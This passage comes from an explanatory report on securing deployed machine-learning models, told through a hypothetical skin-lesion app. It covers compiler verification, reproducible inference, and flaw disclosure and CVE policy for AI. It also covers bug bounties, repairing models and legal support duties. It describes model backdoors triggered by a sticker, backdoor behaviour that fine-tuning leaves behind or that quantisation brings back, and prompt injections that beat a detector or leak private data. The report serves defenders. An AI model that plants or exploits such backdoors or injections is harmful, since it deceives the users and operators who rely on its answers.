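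The most important omission is floating-point arithmetic. TensorRight treats the numbers in a model as integers or as real numbers with unlimited precision, so its proofs ignore rounding. They therefore can't rule out an attack like DcL-BD, which relies entirely on rounding. With unlimited precision, the original and compiled versions of the crafted model would agree on every input, so a proof that they are equal would be correct under that assumption.

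Requiring identical floating-point results would catch the attack but also reject almost every useful optimisation. A weaker proof might show that rounding errors stay small, but it would have to track them through every layer, because the attacker trains the model to turn a tiny difference into a different answer.

### Down to the chip

Rewrite rules don't cover the step where a compiler assigns work to a specialised chip, called an accelerator. The compiler may replace several nested loops with a few commands that tell the accelerator to do the whole calculation. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, September 2026) presents Bolt, which proves that such commands give the same result as the code they replace. Bolt uses a mathematical model of what the accelerator does, whereas most earlier proofs covered only the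 software.

The chip may split an array across several memory banks and process it in a different order from the software. With Bolt, a person rewrites the software's loops to match the chip's and describes where each piece of data goes. A solver then checks that the two calculations agree. The hardest case had 29 loops, nested up to seven deep.

The team tested Bolt on two open-source accelerators. Bolt is still a prototype that needs expert help, and its last step uses particular array sizes because the solver can't handle the general formulas. It also needs a formal description of the chip, which the lesion company would probably struggle to get from a phone manufacturer.

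Cano and colleagues cite TensorRight and the Axon compiler as examples of using proof instead of testing. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes how the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote Axon and its proofs in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. Axon compiles a small language similar to Fortran, not machine learning models, but its structure could suit a larger compiler.

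The Axon compiler's basic translation steps have proofs that hold for every valid program. Its optimisations have no such proofs, so each one produces a certificate, a list of facts meant to show that the optimised program matches the original. A checker that has itself been proved correct examines the certificate, and the compiler discards the optimisation if the check fails. One optimisation wrongly assumed that a variable set to a constant inside a loop always kept that value, and the checker rejected its certificate for a loop that set the variable to several values. Programmers can therefore change an optimisation freely, because a mistake can make the compiled program slower but not incorrect.

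The proofs depend on a description of the processor, and that description can be wrong. Axon treats a fused multiply-add as two operations with two roundings, but the real processor rounds once. The same difference stopped Liu and Tsai from reproducing quantised files. Ordinary testing also found that Axon was using a part of the processor that Apple's operating system reserves for itself, a restriction the description didn't mention. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes an executable version of the processor description for later tests.

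### When the same question gets two answers

Without a proof, a company can compare the deployed model's outputs with those of a trusted copy. An exact comparison would be best, but a language model on a busy server may answer the same request differently each time, even with the randomness setting at zero. Many engineers blamed parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable order.

In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines gave a different explanation, which Willison quotes. A server groups requests into batches, whose size depends on how many people are using the server at that moment. The programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, called kernels, may add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Most kernels give identical results when run twice on the same batch, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's forum. The user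 can't see the batch, so the answer appears to change at random.

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order for each request, whatever else is in the batch. For example, a kernel might always divide a long sum into pieces of a fixed length, even when a different division would use the chip better. With these kernels, an auditor who had the same model, software and type of chip could send the same request to the deployed model and to their own copy, and expect identical output. Any difference would show that something had changed.

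Batch-invariant kernels are slower than standard ones. In one test by Thinking Machines, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42, or by 61.5 per cent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35 per cent for a later version in SGLang, the serving software. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that this slows all of a server's work, even if only a few requests need repeatable answers. A company could keep one slower server for audits, but the audits would then test that server and not the ones its customers use.

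Repeatable answers can still be wrong, because a backdoored model with batch-invariant kernels gives the attacker's answer every time the input contains the trigger. The kernels also don't make different types of chip produce the same output, so they wouldn't prevent backdoors that work on one type of chip but not another.

### How much difference to allow

When exact comparison isn't possible, someone has to choose a tolerance. To reduce false alarms, Cano and colleagues made their reference program use the chip's approximations of functions such as exponentials and, like the chip, replace extremely small numbers with zero.

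Liu and Tsai tried to set a tolerance for differences in the weights of a quantised model. They measured how much honest builds differed from one another, then tested whether tampering would stand out. Random changes spread evenly across the model stood out only when they affected more than about 0.2 per cent of the weights. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could therefore change about 3 million without exceeding the limit, and more if the verifier accepted a wider range of build environments. A change aimed at the part of the model that represents words also escaped detection. They concluded that verifiers should rely on exact rebuilding rather than tolerances.

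Neither approach would reliably catch a difference that appears only on inputs containing a trigger. Comparing outputs checks only the inputs that somebody runs, however strict the tolerance. A draft standard that Liu and Tsai discuss would record an allowed error for each layer of a model, but an attacker could keep each change below the limit.

### What the lesion company could check today

If the publisher signed the stranger's model, the company should first verify the signature against the publisher's expected identity. If not, it can record the file's hash, which will reveal later changes but not earlier ones. It should then sign its own trained model together with the label file, the image-scaling settings and everything else that affects an answer, and set the build machine to reject any bundle that fails verification.

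Next, the company can compile the model on two separate machines. One should use the downloaded compiler and the other a copy of the same version built from the published source, with the same settings. If the compiled files match, an attacker could have tampered with them only by compromising both machines or the compiler's source. If they differ, the company has to find out why before it releases either. It should keep the build attestation with the files so that it can identify affected releases if someone later finds a flaw in the compiler.

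Phones process one photograph at a time, so changes in batch size aren't a problem. The company could make comparisons more exact by using integer arithmetic for most of the model. Integers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total doesn't overflow, so any difference in those sums would point to a fault rather than rounding. The steps that convert between integers and other number formats could still give different results on different chips.

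When a phone installs an app, the phone's operating system checks the app's signature, which covers any model packaged inside the app. If the app downloads new models later, its developer has to add a separate check for them, and the app should keep using the old model when that check fails.

The company can't yet prove that the compiled model gives the same answer as the trained one for every photograph. TensorRight covers many of one compiler's rules, Bolt covers two research accelerators, and neither accounts for all the rounding on a real phone. The company also can't do the independent rebuild if the chip needs a compiler whose source is secret.

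## How is a security flaw in a deployed model reported and repaired?

The lesion company can't prove that the model it ships is sound, so some flaws will reach users' phones, and outsiders may find them first. For ordinary software, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the supplier privately, the supplier prepares a fix, and they publish the details once users can install it.

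Suppose a researcher discovers that a small blue sticker beside a mole can make the app answer "harmless". The backdoor came with the stranger's model. The company's own training weakened but didn't remove it, so the sticker works on about 60 per cent of photographs.

### From report to update

A researcher who finds a flaw needs somewhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. Reporting a flaw may also not lead to a repair. In a case Piao and colleagues cite, researchers told the makers of several commercial language systems that one invisible character could disrupt those systems. The researchers got little response, and most of the makers did not fix the problem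 at the time.

The company then has to reproduce the flaw. Many software flaws appear every time someone repeats the same steps on the same version, but the sticker fails four times in ten. OpenAI (2026) deals with this by requiring an attack that hijacks one of its agents to work at least half the time to qualify for a reward. Ten attempts are too few to tell reliably whether an attack meets that requirement. An attack that works 30 per cent of the time has a 15 per cent chance of succeeding in five or more of ten attempts, and one that works 60 per cent of the time has a 17 per cent chance of succeeding in four or fewer.

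The company must also know which model the researcher used. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told them that they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it, because a model such as Claude comes in several versions and modes and runs inside other companies' products. Most of the systems' forms ask only for the model's name. If the model runs on a server, its developer may update it without users noticing, and nobody outside the company can then repeat the test. The lesion company can identify its model more easily because the researcher can send the hash of the model file.

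Engineers usually rate the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, based partly on its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The harm from a model's wrong answer depends much more on the product that uses it. If a gardening app also used the stranger's model to identify plants, the sticker might make the model mistake a rose for a tulip. The stranger could confirm that the backdoor exists, but could not give it a single severity score that suited both apps.

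A programmer can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines, but nobody can read through a model's weights and correct the faulty ones. AI has made fixing ordinary software faster. At a forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery held by the CVE Program (2026), a speaker from the bank Capital One said that about 80 per cent of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes, though people still reviewed them.

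To test a software fix, a programmer repeats the steps that used to cause the failure. The lesion company would need to try the sticker on many photographs. If the sticker changed none of 300 answers, the company could be about 95 per cent confident that it worked less than 1 per cent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The result would apply only to similar photographs and stickers, and only to the compiled version the company tested.

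The company then distributes the repaired model as an update. Attackers can compare the two versions to learn what changed, so users who delay the update may be in more danger than before its release.

### Why model flaws fit poorly into the CVE system

Defenders track software flaws through Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number. The flaw in PyTorch's restricted loading mode, for example, is CVE-2025-32434. Each record names the affected product and versions, so a company can check it against the bill of materials for its own product. To qualify, a flaw must be a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

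NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model's behaviour seldom qualifies for a CVE. The paper's two tests are whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a CVE number to help its users fix it. Adversarial noise can fool almost any image classifier, so a CVE record for this flaw in the lesion model would give its users nothing they could act on.

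NVIDIA compares such attacks to SQL injection, in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database and the database runs part of it as a command. The fault is in the website, because the database is working as designed. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but nobody can yet do that reliably inside a language model.

NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately backdoored, because the backdoor is reproducible and belongs to a particular file. The blue sticker backdoor would qualify. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers checks on where data and models came from. Those checks wouldn't help if the stranger had planted the backdoor and signed the model with a genuine key, but a CVE record could warn everyone who had downloaded it. NVIDIA publishes both models and the software that runs them, so under its rule it would avoid some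 CVE records but receive others.

The CVE programme has moved slowly towards a similar position. At a workshop in October 2024, it presented rules that allow CVE numbers for flaws in any technology, including AI (CVE Program, 2024). Its AI working group then surveyed members about which cases deserve a number and got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook that covers prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in applications, not in models. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, the group's early thinking was that a prompt that only gets past a content filter generally shouldn't receive a number, but an injection with an ordinary security effect might.

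For example, a flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and discuss code, could let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private discussion. The record of the flaw, reproduced in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025), lists the affected versions, from 16.0 onwards, and three fixed versions, 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. GitLab's customers could therefore fix it like any other flaw, by installing an update.

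Longpre and colleagues count only two CVE records related to machine learning, which is too low because it leaves out GitLab's. The total depends on what counts as related to machine learning. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) separates attacks on models from flaws in the AI supply chain.

A newer CVE Program project, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they find with AI in other suppliers' software. The companies must provide reproducible evidence, have a person check it and propose a fix where feasible. If the supplier doesn't assign its own CVE numbers and nobody else has assigned one within 72 hours, the AI company may publish the record. The pilot won't help anyone report a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model produce something its developer forbids. It may also add to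 the workload of people who already struggle to keep up. Participants in the CVE Program's forum complained of duplicate reports, false alarms and flaws in abandoned projects.

### What developers will pay for

In 2025, Google separated its rewards for AI flaws from an older programme, as its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* confirms. It pays up to $30,000 for reports of problems such as data theft, unauthorised actions or a stolen model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as excluded. However, Longpre and colleagues found that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends content violations elsewhere. Google therefore seems to care more about what an attack achieves than about how it works.

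OpenAI launched a separate programme for safety flaws in March 2026. It covers text from outsiders that makes an agent leak a user's data or do something harmful. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for certain kinds. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked approved applicants to find one prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry.

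OpenAI may also reward reports of other flaws if the flaws lead directly to user harm and discrete steps would fix them. Many flaws in a model's behaviour have no such fix.

Piao and colleagues found a similar pattern across the industry. They found model extraction (copying a model by querying it) in scope 90 per cent of the time, prompt injection 71 per cent, jailbreaking 27 per cent and hallucination (a model making things up) 17 per cent. Companies have good reason to be selective, because anyone can reword a jailbreak and submit it again. But someone who finds a serious jailbreak outside a private campaign gets little for reporting it. Longpre and colleagues note that many people post jailbreaks on social media instead.

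### Flaws that affect several developers

An attack that works on one company's model often works on others. To report it to all of them, the finder has to complete a separate form for each company. The forms for the 12 systems Longpre and colleagues surveyed have between 7 and 53 fields. There is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same weakness.

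*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and protect honest researchers from legal action, and a shared way to distribute the reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could distribute them. Each report would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags that concerned them. For example, Meta might follow the tag for its model "Llama 3.3", while a government agency might follow reports about cybersecurity.

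FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting flaws, puts part of this into practice. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The finder indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether a malicious person could use it, and the form then shows only the relevant questions. It turns the answers into a report that other software can read, and the finder chooses which developers, coordinators and databases receive it. By default the system does not store reports, because attackers would try to steal a central collection of unrepaired flaws.

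OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the vulnerability coordinator CERT, among others, helped develop FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations involved have promised to connect to it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI does not oblige a company that receives a report to repair the flaw.

### Ways to repair a model

A company can repair a flaw by changing the model, going back to an older one or changing the software around it. The times in the table are rough estimates for a small company. Some of the results come from related experiments rather than repairs to a product already in use.

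| Repair | Time | Main cost | How it fails | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input or output filter | Hours to days | Blocks some harmless material | Attackers change the wording or pattern | Improved injections beat PIGuard in 28 per cent of cases (Ma and colleagues, 2026) |
| Rollback | Minutes on a server, days on phones | Loses later improvements | The old version has the same flaw or others | Anthropic reversed a faulty change after about 10 days on one model and 18 on another (2025) |
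| Fine-tuning | Days | New data and tests | Part of the flaw remains, or later changes restore it | A backdoor's success fell from 100 per cent to 24 and 18 per cent in two models (Chen and colleagues, 2025) |
| Retraining | Weeks or longer | Data, computing and a full set of tests | Bad data go unnoticed again | Stronger training cut the miss rate on poisoned data from 21.7 to 12.8 per cent (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) |
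| Unlearning | Days | May damage related abilities | Further training or quantisation restores the behaviour | Behaviour seen in under 1 per cent of answers rose to as much as 87 per cent after quantisation (Egashira and colleagues, 2025) |
| Change to the surrounding system | Days to weeks | Removes useful functions | Attackers use whatever the new rules allow | CaMeL cut successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 52.4 per cent to none, and completed tasks from 66.7 to 26.3 per cent (Ma and colleagues, 2026) |

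The quickest repair for the blue-sticker backdoor is a filter that rejects photographs containing colours skin doesn't have. An attacker might get past it with a duller blue that still activates the backdoor. The filter would also reject honest users' photographs that show a tattoo or a blue sleeve.

Rollback wouldn't help, because every version of the lesion model started from the same backdoored file. Rollback suits flaws that arrived with a recent update, as Anthropic's did, provided somebody notices them. If the company goes back to an older model, it should release that model under a new version number. The app can then keep refusing old versions, which an attacker might otherwise install to bring back flaws the company had fixed.

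Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. The company could add blue stickers to some of its photographs, keep the correct labels and train the model until it ignored the stickers. This requires knowing the trigger, and it may leave a second backdoor untouched. Chen and colleagues' further training wasn't aimed at the trigger, which may be why some of the backdoor survived.

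Retraining from random weights would remove anything hidden in the stranger's model. But the company used that model because it had too few photographs to train its own, so it would probably need to find another model that it could trust. Zhang and colleagues' result concerns a different problem, where the poisoned labels stayed in the training data.

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training examples without repeating all the training. In one approach, a company divides its data into, for example, ten parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If one clinic's photographs are found to be bad and are all in one part, the company retrains only the model for that part, which takes about a tenth of the computation. Other methods adjust the finished weights until the model no longer shows the unwanted behaviour. These methods take less computation,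 but they may suppress the behaviour without removing its cause.

Fine-tuning and unlearning can also change the weights too little for a repair to survive quantisation, because the old and repaired weights may round to the same value. Egashira and colleagues' results show that bad behaviour can return, but they do not show how often a repair made in good faith fails this way.

Changing the surrounding system limits the harm but leaves the flaw in place. The NCSC also warns that restricting a model may restrict its benefits. For example, having a clinic take the photographs for insurance claims would be slower for users but would protect against stickers of any colour.

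The company can combine several of these measures. It could release the colour check immediately, warn insurers to accept only photographs taken at a clinic, and fine-tune the model for the next update while it looks for a better starting model.

### When an update makes some answers worse

Changing the weights to correct some answers can spoil others. Suppose the company tests two versions on the same 10,000 images. The old model is right on 9,000 and the new one on 9,200. The update looks like an improvement of 200 images, but it corrects 600 of the old model's 1,000 errors and introduces 400 new ones:

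9,000 + 600 − 400 = 9,200

Half of the new model's 800 errors are therefore on images that the old model got right. Researchers call these reversals negative flips. The company can't count them from the accuracy figures alone, because an update that corrected 200 errors and introduced none would score 9,200, and so would one that corrected all 1,000 and introduced 800. It has to compare the models image by image.

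A user doesn't experience average accuracy. Suppose a clinic uses the app to monitor 20 moles on one patient, and the old model was right about all of them. The update reverses 400 of every 9,000 correct answers, or 4.4 per cent. If the reversals are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 answers becomes wrong is

1 − (1 − 400/9,000)²⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a mole's result changes from "see a doctor" to "harmless" after an update, the clinic may conclude that the mole has improved when only the model has changed. The clinic may also have learned which photographs the old model handled badly and stopped relying on it for those. The update makes that knowledge out of date, and the new model may do worst on the kinds of photographs for which the clinic trusted the old one. The company should tell users when the model changes and store the version number with each result.

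One way to reduce reversals is to penalise the new model during training when it departs from correct answers the old one gave:

total error = error on the labels + λ × difference from the old model's scores

The company calculates the second term only for images the old model got right. A larger λ preserves more of the old behaviour but may prevent some corrections. The company might get a model that corrects 300 errors and introduces 100, which would also score 9,200 but with a quarter of the reversals.

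Training briefly from the old weights also tends to preserve old answers. Some reversals happen by chance, because two models trained on the same data from different random starting points will disagree on some images. Averaging the scores of several models reduces these reversals, but running five models takes about five times the computing, which may be too much for a phone. The company could also keep the old model and use the new one only on photographs that contain a sticker. This protects most users' results but depends on detecting the stickers.

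Whichever method it chooses, the company should decide before release how many reversals it will accept, with a stricter limit for melanomas than for harmless moles. The 400 new errors would be far more serious if they were all missed melanomas than if they were all false alarms.

A repair can also expose an existing fault, as happened when Anthropic removed the workaround that had been hiding a compiler bug. After an update, a company should therefore rerun the tests for every earlier flaw as well as the latest one.

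### Copies that a fix does not reach

Suppose the stranger learns about the blue sticker and publishes a repaired model. The lesion app doesn't change, because the company fine-tuned its own copy of the old weights. Ordinary software has the same problem when programmers copy code, as SGLang's developers did from vLLM. But SGLang's developers could make the same correction in their copy, which is seldom possible with weights.

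Let *w* be the old base weights, *d* the changes made by the lesion company's training and *p* the stranger's repair. The repaired base model is *w* + *p*, and the company's model is *w* + *d*. The company could try *w* + *d* + *p*, but its training may have altered the weights that *p* was meant to correct, and adding the changes together doesn't work if the new model has a different structure. It is safer to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired model, which requires the original photographs and a full set of tests.

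Somebody then has to quantise the result again, check that the repair still works after the rounding, and compile it for each chip. The number of files grows quickly. If 20 companies fine-tune a base model and each publishes its version in nine quantised formats, there are 180 files, and compiling each for five kinds of chip makes 900.

Some of these copies may not have the flaw. Fine-tuning may have nearly removed a backdoor from one copy, while another may show the flaw only when built with a particular compiler. An accurate warning would therefore list the tested combinations of model copy and compiler.

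Anyone trying to get a fix to a deployed copy of a model would need to know which release the copy came from, ideally by its hash, and how its maker trained, quantised and compiled it. They would also need to know how to contact someone able to replace it. A website's download count provides none of this information, and Liu and Tsai's survey of popular repositories suggests that the technical details are often missing there too.

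Ordinary software suppliers have a similar difficulty. At the CVE Program's forum, a speaker from Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to tell which products contain a flawed component, and recommended putting a standard reference to each component's source in the bill of materials. The CVE Board has also discussed a pilot that would let a supplier such as Microsoft add its own status to the record of a flaw in someone else's component. A company that had fine-tuned someone else's model could use such a record to say whether its version had the flaw and which release fixed it.

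Tags could help the stranger warn people they don't know about. If the lesion company subscribed to reports about its base model, it would hear about the sticker without registering with the stranger. It would have to keep the subscription and the record of its model's origin for as long as people used the app. Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning for future work, so FLARE-AI can alert the developers the finder selects but can't trace the models derived from theirs. If a volunteer quantised the model and then stopped maintaining it, a warning might not reach anyone who could replace the file.

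## Who must support a deployed model, and for how long?

A warning about a flawed model does little good if the company that receives it no longer maintains the product. Cars, medical devices and industrial machines often stay in use for ten or twenty years, while developers replace models, frameworks and compilers within months. People may keep using the lesion app for as long as they have moles to monitor, but the tools used to build it could be out of date in a year or two.

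Leverett, Clayton and Anderson described this mismatch in *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'* (2017), after a research project for the European Commission. They asked who would supply security patches in 2030, 2040 and 2050 for a car that went on sale in 2020. At the time, most two-year-old phones no longer got patches because handset makers and network operators failed to coordinate. A 25-year-old Land Rover exported from Britain to Kenya would be much harder to support.

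A regulator could force carmakers to publish their source code after ten years so that other people could maintain it. Leverett and colleagues doubt that this would work, because testing is expensive. Carmakers test software in a "lab car", a rig that contains every processor in the vehicle and equipment to simulate driving. Each rig costs at least $50,000, so carmakers prefer to rebuild them for new models rather than keep 200 old ones, which would tie up at least $10 million. The researchers suspect that regulators will have to compel manufacturers to keep patching for decades. Scrapping cars early would be a poor alternative, because building a car takes about as much energy as it burns in fuel over its life.

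A carmaker that wants to patch a component it bought may be unable to, because suppliers often refuse to guarantee long-term maintenance or hand over the source code. Leverett and colleagues suggest tying patches to the sale of spare parts. A wing mirror with a lane-keeping camera can cost $1,000 to replace, compared with $100 for an ordinary motorised one. Income from such parts gives the supplier a reason to keep old systems working.

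The stranger's model is a similar component. The lesion company has the weights but not the training data or the training program, so it can adjust the model but can't rebuild it. Testing is cheaper than for a car because old phones cost much less than a lab car, but the company also has to keep the patients' photographs, the dermatologists' labels and a computer that can still run the old compiler. Supporting old formats can itself be a security weakness, as it was in Keras.

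When nobody has a clear duty to maintain a product, each party can blame another. In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told hospitals to stop using the Hospira Symbiq infusion pump, a year after a researcher showed that an attacker could change its dose settings over WiFi. Researchers had found similar problems in at least 300 other devices, but the FDA was unwilling to investigate how many were vulnerable. Manufacturers said hospitals should block attacks at the firewall, and hospitals said manufacturers should make devices nobody could hack.

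### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes the manufacturer responsible for support. The manufacturer is whoever markets a product under their own name, even if another firm built it or users pay nothing. The Act covers most hardware and software that businesses supply in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the rest will apply from 11 December 2027.

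The Act exempts medical devices and type-approved vehicles, which have their own rules. An app that tells people whether to see a doctor about a mole is almost certainly a medical device, and so exempt. But if the lesion company also sold an app that recommends sun cream from a photograph of the user's skin, built on the same stranger's model, the Act would cover that app.

A manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people will probably use the product. The period must be at least five years, or the expected time in use if that is shorter. An industrial robot with an expected life of 20 years should in principle get about 20 years of support. The manufacturer may also consider how long suppliers support the main components and how long competitors support similar products. Considering competitors' periods could keep support short across a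 whole industry, because each firm can point to the others. If market data suggest that support for some type of product is inadequate, the Commission can set a longer minimum for it.

Before paying, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Where technically feasible, the product must notify its users when that date arrives. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later.

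Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities in components that others made. A manufacturer that finds one must report it to whoever maintains the component, fix it in its own product and share any fix it has written. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to settle long-term maintenance before they choose a supplier, though suppliers can still refuse to provide it. A firm that sells a component separately is also a manufacturer and has its own support period.

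If a manufacturer learns that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also tell affected users what they can do to protect themselves. Authorities can't fine a small company for missing the 24-hour deadline.

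The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A backdoor that responds to a blue sticker clearly fits this definition. Adversarial examples arguably fit too, though no manufacturer can make a model completely immune to them. The Act requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities "effectively" but does not require them to eliminate every one, so regulators and courts will have to decide how much protection is enough.

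### When retraining makes a new product

A change to a product already on sale, whatever its size, counts as a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. The company could replace every weight in the sun-cream app's model without making a substantial modification if the app still did the same job and remained as secure.

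Other retraining would probably count. If the company began to train on users' corrections without checking them, the app would become less secure. Training the model to recognise skin disease would change the app's purpose and probably make the app a medical device.

Anyone other than the manufacturer who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part affected, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. Suppose a pharmacy chain fine-tunes the sun-cream model for its own brands and offers the new version to customers. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so the chain would struggle to show that the original company was still responsible for any part of the model's behaviour.

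After releasing a substantially modified version of its software, a manufacturer may stop fixing older versions only if their users can move to the latest one free of charge and without paying to change their hardware or other software. This suits models well because testing one repaired model is easier than testing five. But if the new model runs too slowly on a six-year-old phone, the manufacturer can't tell the owner to buy a new phone and must keep repairing the old model until support for it ends.

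### Rules for high-risk AI, medical devices and vehicles

When the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, Article 15 will require those systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but it doesn't specify a number of years. The threats it lists include data poisoning and adversarial examples.

A product that falls under both Acts can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting the European Union's cyber resilience requirements and showing in its declaration of conformity that it has the necessary protection. It must meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately. The lesion app can't use this route if it is a medical device, because the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover medical devices. The company would then have to show by other means that the app was secure enough.

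In the United States, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan when it asks the FDA to authorise a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make to the device's AI, how it will test them and what risks they bring. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The lesion company might get permission to retrain on new photographs of adults as long as the model misses no more than 5 melanomas in 100. The plan wouldn't cover extending the app to children, and it doesn't oblige the company to release any updates. A separate US law requires makers of connected medical devices to plan how they will find and fix vulnerabilities after sale.

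UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system, and Regulation 156 requires them to run one for software updates. Under Regulation 155, a carmaker's responsibility for a vehicle type lasts until no vehicle of that type is still in operation. The regulation requires the carmaker to have processes for monitoring and responding to threats, but it doesn't entitle the owner of a particular car to a patch.

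| Rules | Who is responsible | For how long | Does retraining count as a new product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer, or anyone who substantially modifies the product and sells it | At least five years, or the expected time in use if shorter | Only if it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the purpose |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, who places the system on the market | The system's life, with no fixed number of years | It needs a new assessment if it is a substantial modification; changes to a learning system that the provider planned and had assessed in advance are not |
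| FDA change control plans | The device manufacturer | No fixed number of years | Not if the change stays within the authorised plan |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | The vehicle manufacturer | Until no vehicle of that type is in operation | The approval authority must consider it if it affects something the authority approved |

### Hosted models and abandoned weights

None of these rules guarantees that a supplier's model will last as long as the product that depends on it. A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, and the supplier can retire it on the date its terms allow. Many suppliers let customers pin a version, so their software keeps using one named release instead of switching automatically to the newest. Pinning prevents unexpected changes until the supplier retires that release.

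Suppose the lesion company uses a hosted language model to summarise clinic letters, and the supplier retires each version after 18 months. During five years of support, the company would have to change models three times and repeat its tests each time. Suppose also that each change spoils 4.4 per cent of the answers that were right before, as in the earlier example of the mole classifier. If the changes are independent, the share of originally correct answers that stay correct throughout is

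(1 − 0.044)³ ≈ 0.87

About 13 per cent would therefore be wrong at some stage, even if average accuracy rose every time.

The Cyber Resilience Act treats remote computing as part of a product if the product cannot work without it and the manufacturer designed it or was responsible for its development. A model that the lesion company ran on its own server would qualify. A general-purpose model that another firm developed for thousands of customers may not. If it doesn't, the company's best protection is a contract that guarantees the model for as long as the product needs it.

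An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. A company's copy keeps working after the publisher loses interest, and nobody can switch it off remotely, but the publisher may never have promised to fix anything. If the publisher uploaded the base model as a hobby, the Act probably gives them no duties, because it applies to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

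The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives lighter duties to "open-source software stewards", organisations that provide sustained support for free software intended for commercial use. Stewards need a cybersecurity policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but they can't be fined under it. Someone who uploads a model and provides no further support isn't a steward. It is unclear whether a model with public weights and secret training data counts as open-source software, since the Act's definition requires openly shared source code and the right to modify it.

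A company that builds a commercial product on model weights that nobody maintains takes on full responsibility for them. It must take due care in choosing the weights and deal with any vulnerability in them, even if nobody responds when it reports one. A free model may cost more over five years than one with a paid maintenance contract.

### Maintenance that nobody gets round to

Companies with a duty to maintain a product may still put the work off. When a shortcut creates extra work later, programmers call that work technical debt. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on it in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*. They searched four databases, found 1,351 papers and kept the 60 that directly discussed technical debt in AI systems. From these they identified 31 kinds of debt and linked them to safety and security problems.

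Poorly managed data appeared most often, in 27 papers (45 per cent). Only 9 papers (15 per cent) discussed known defects that developers had left for later. Tukur and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a program that sometimes produces invalid numbers during training. The team notes the fault but gives it a low priority, and it gets worse until training fails just before an important release. In a real case at Google, the XLA team's fuzzer found a bug, but nobody had finished repairing it when a customer found it days later.

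The review connects four kinds of debt with missed security patches:

- **Leftover libraries** (3 papers). In the review's example, a company replaces a toolkit but leaves it installed, and months later a scanner finds a critical flaw in it.
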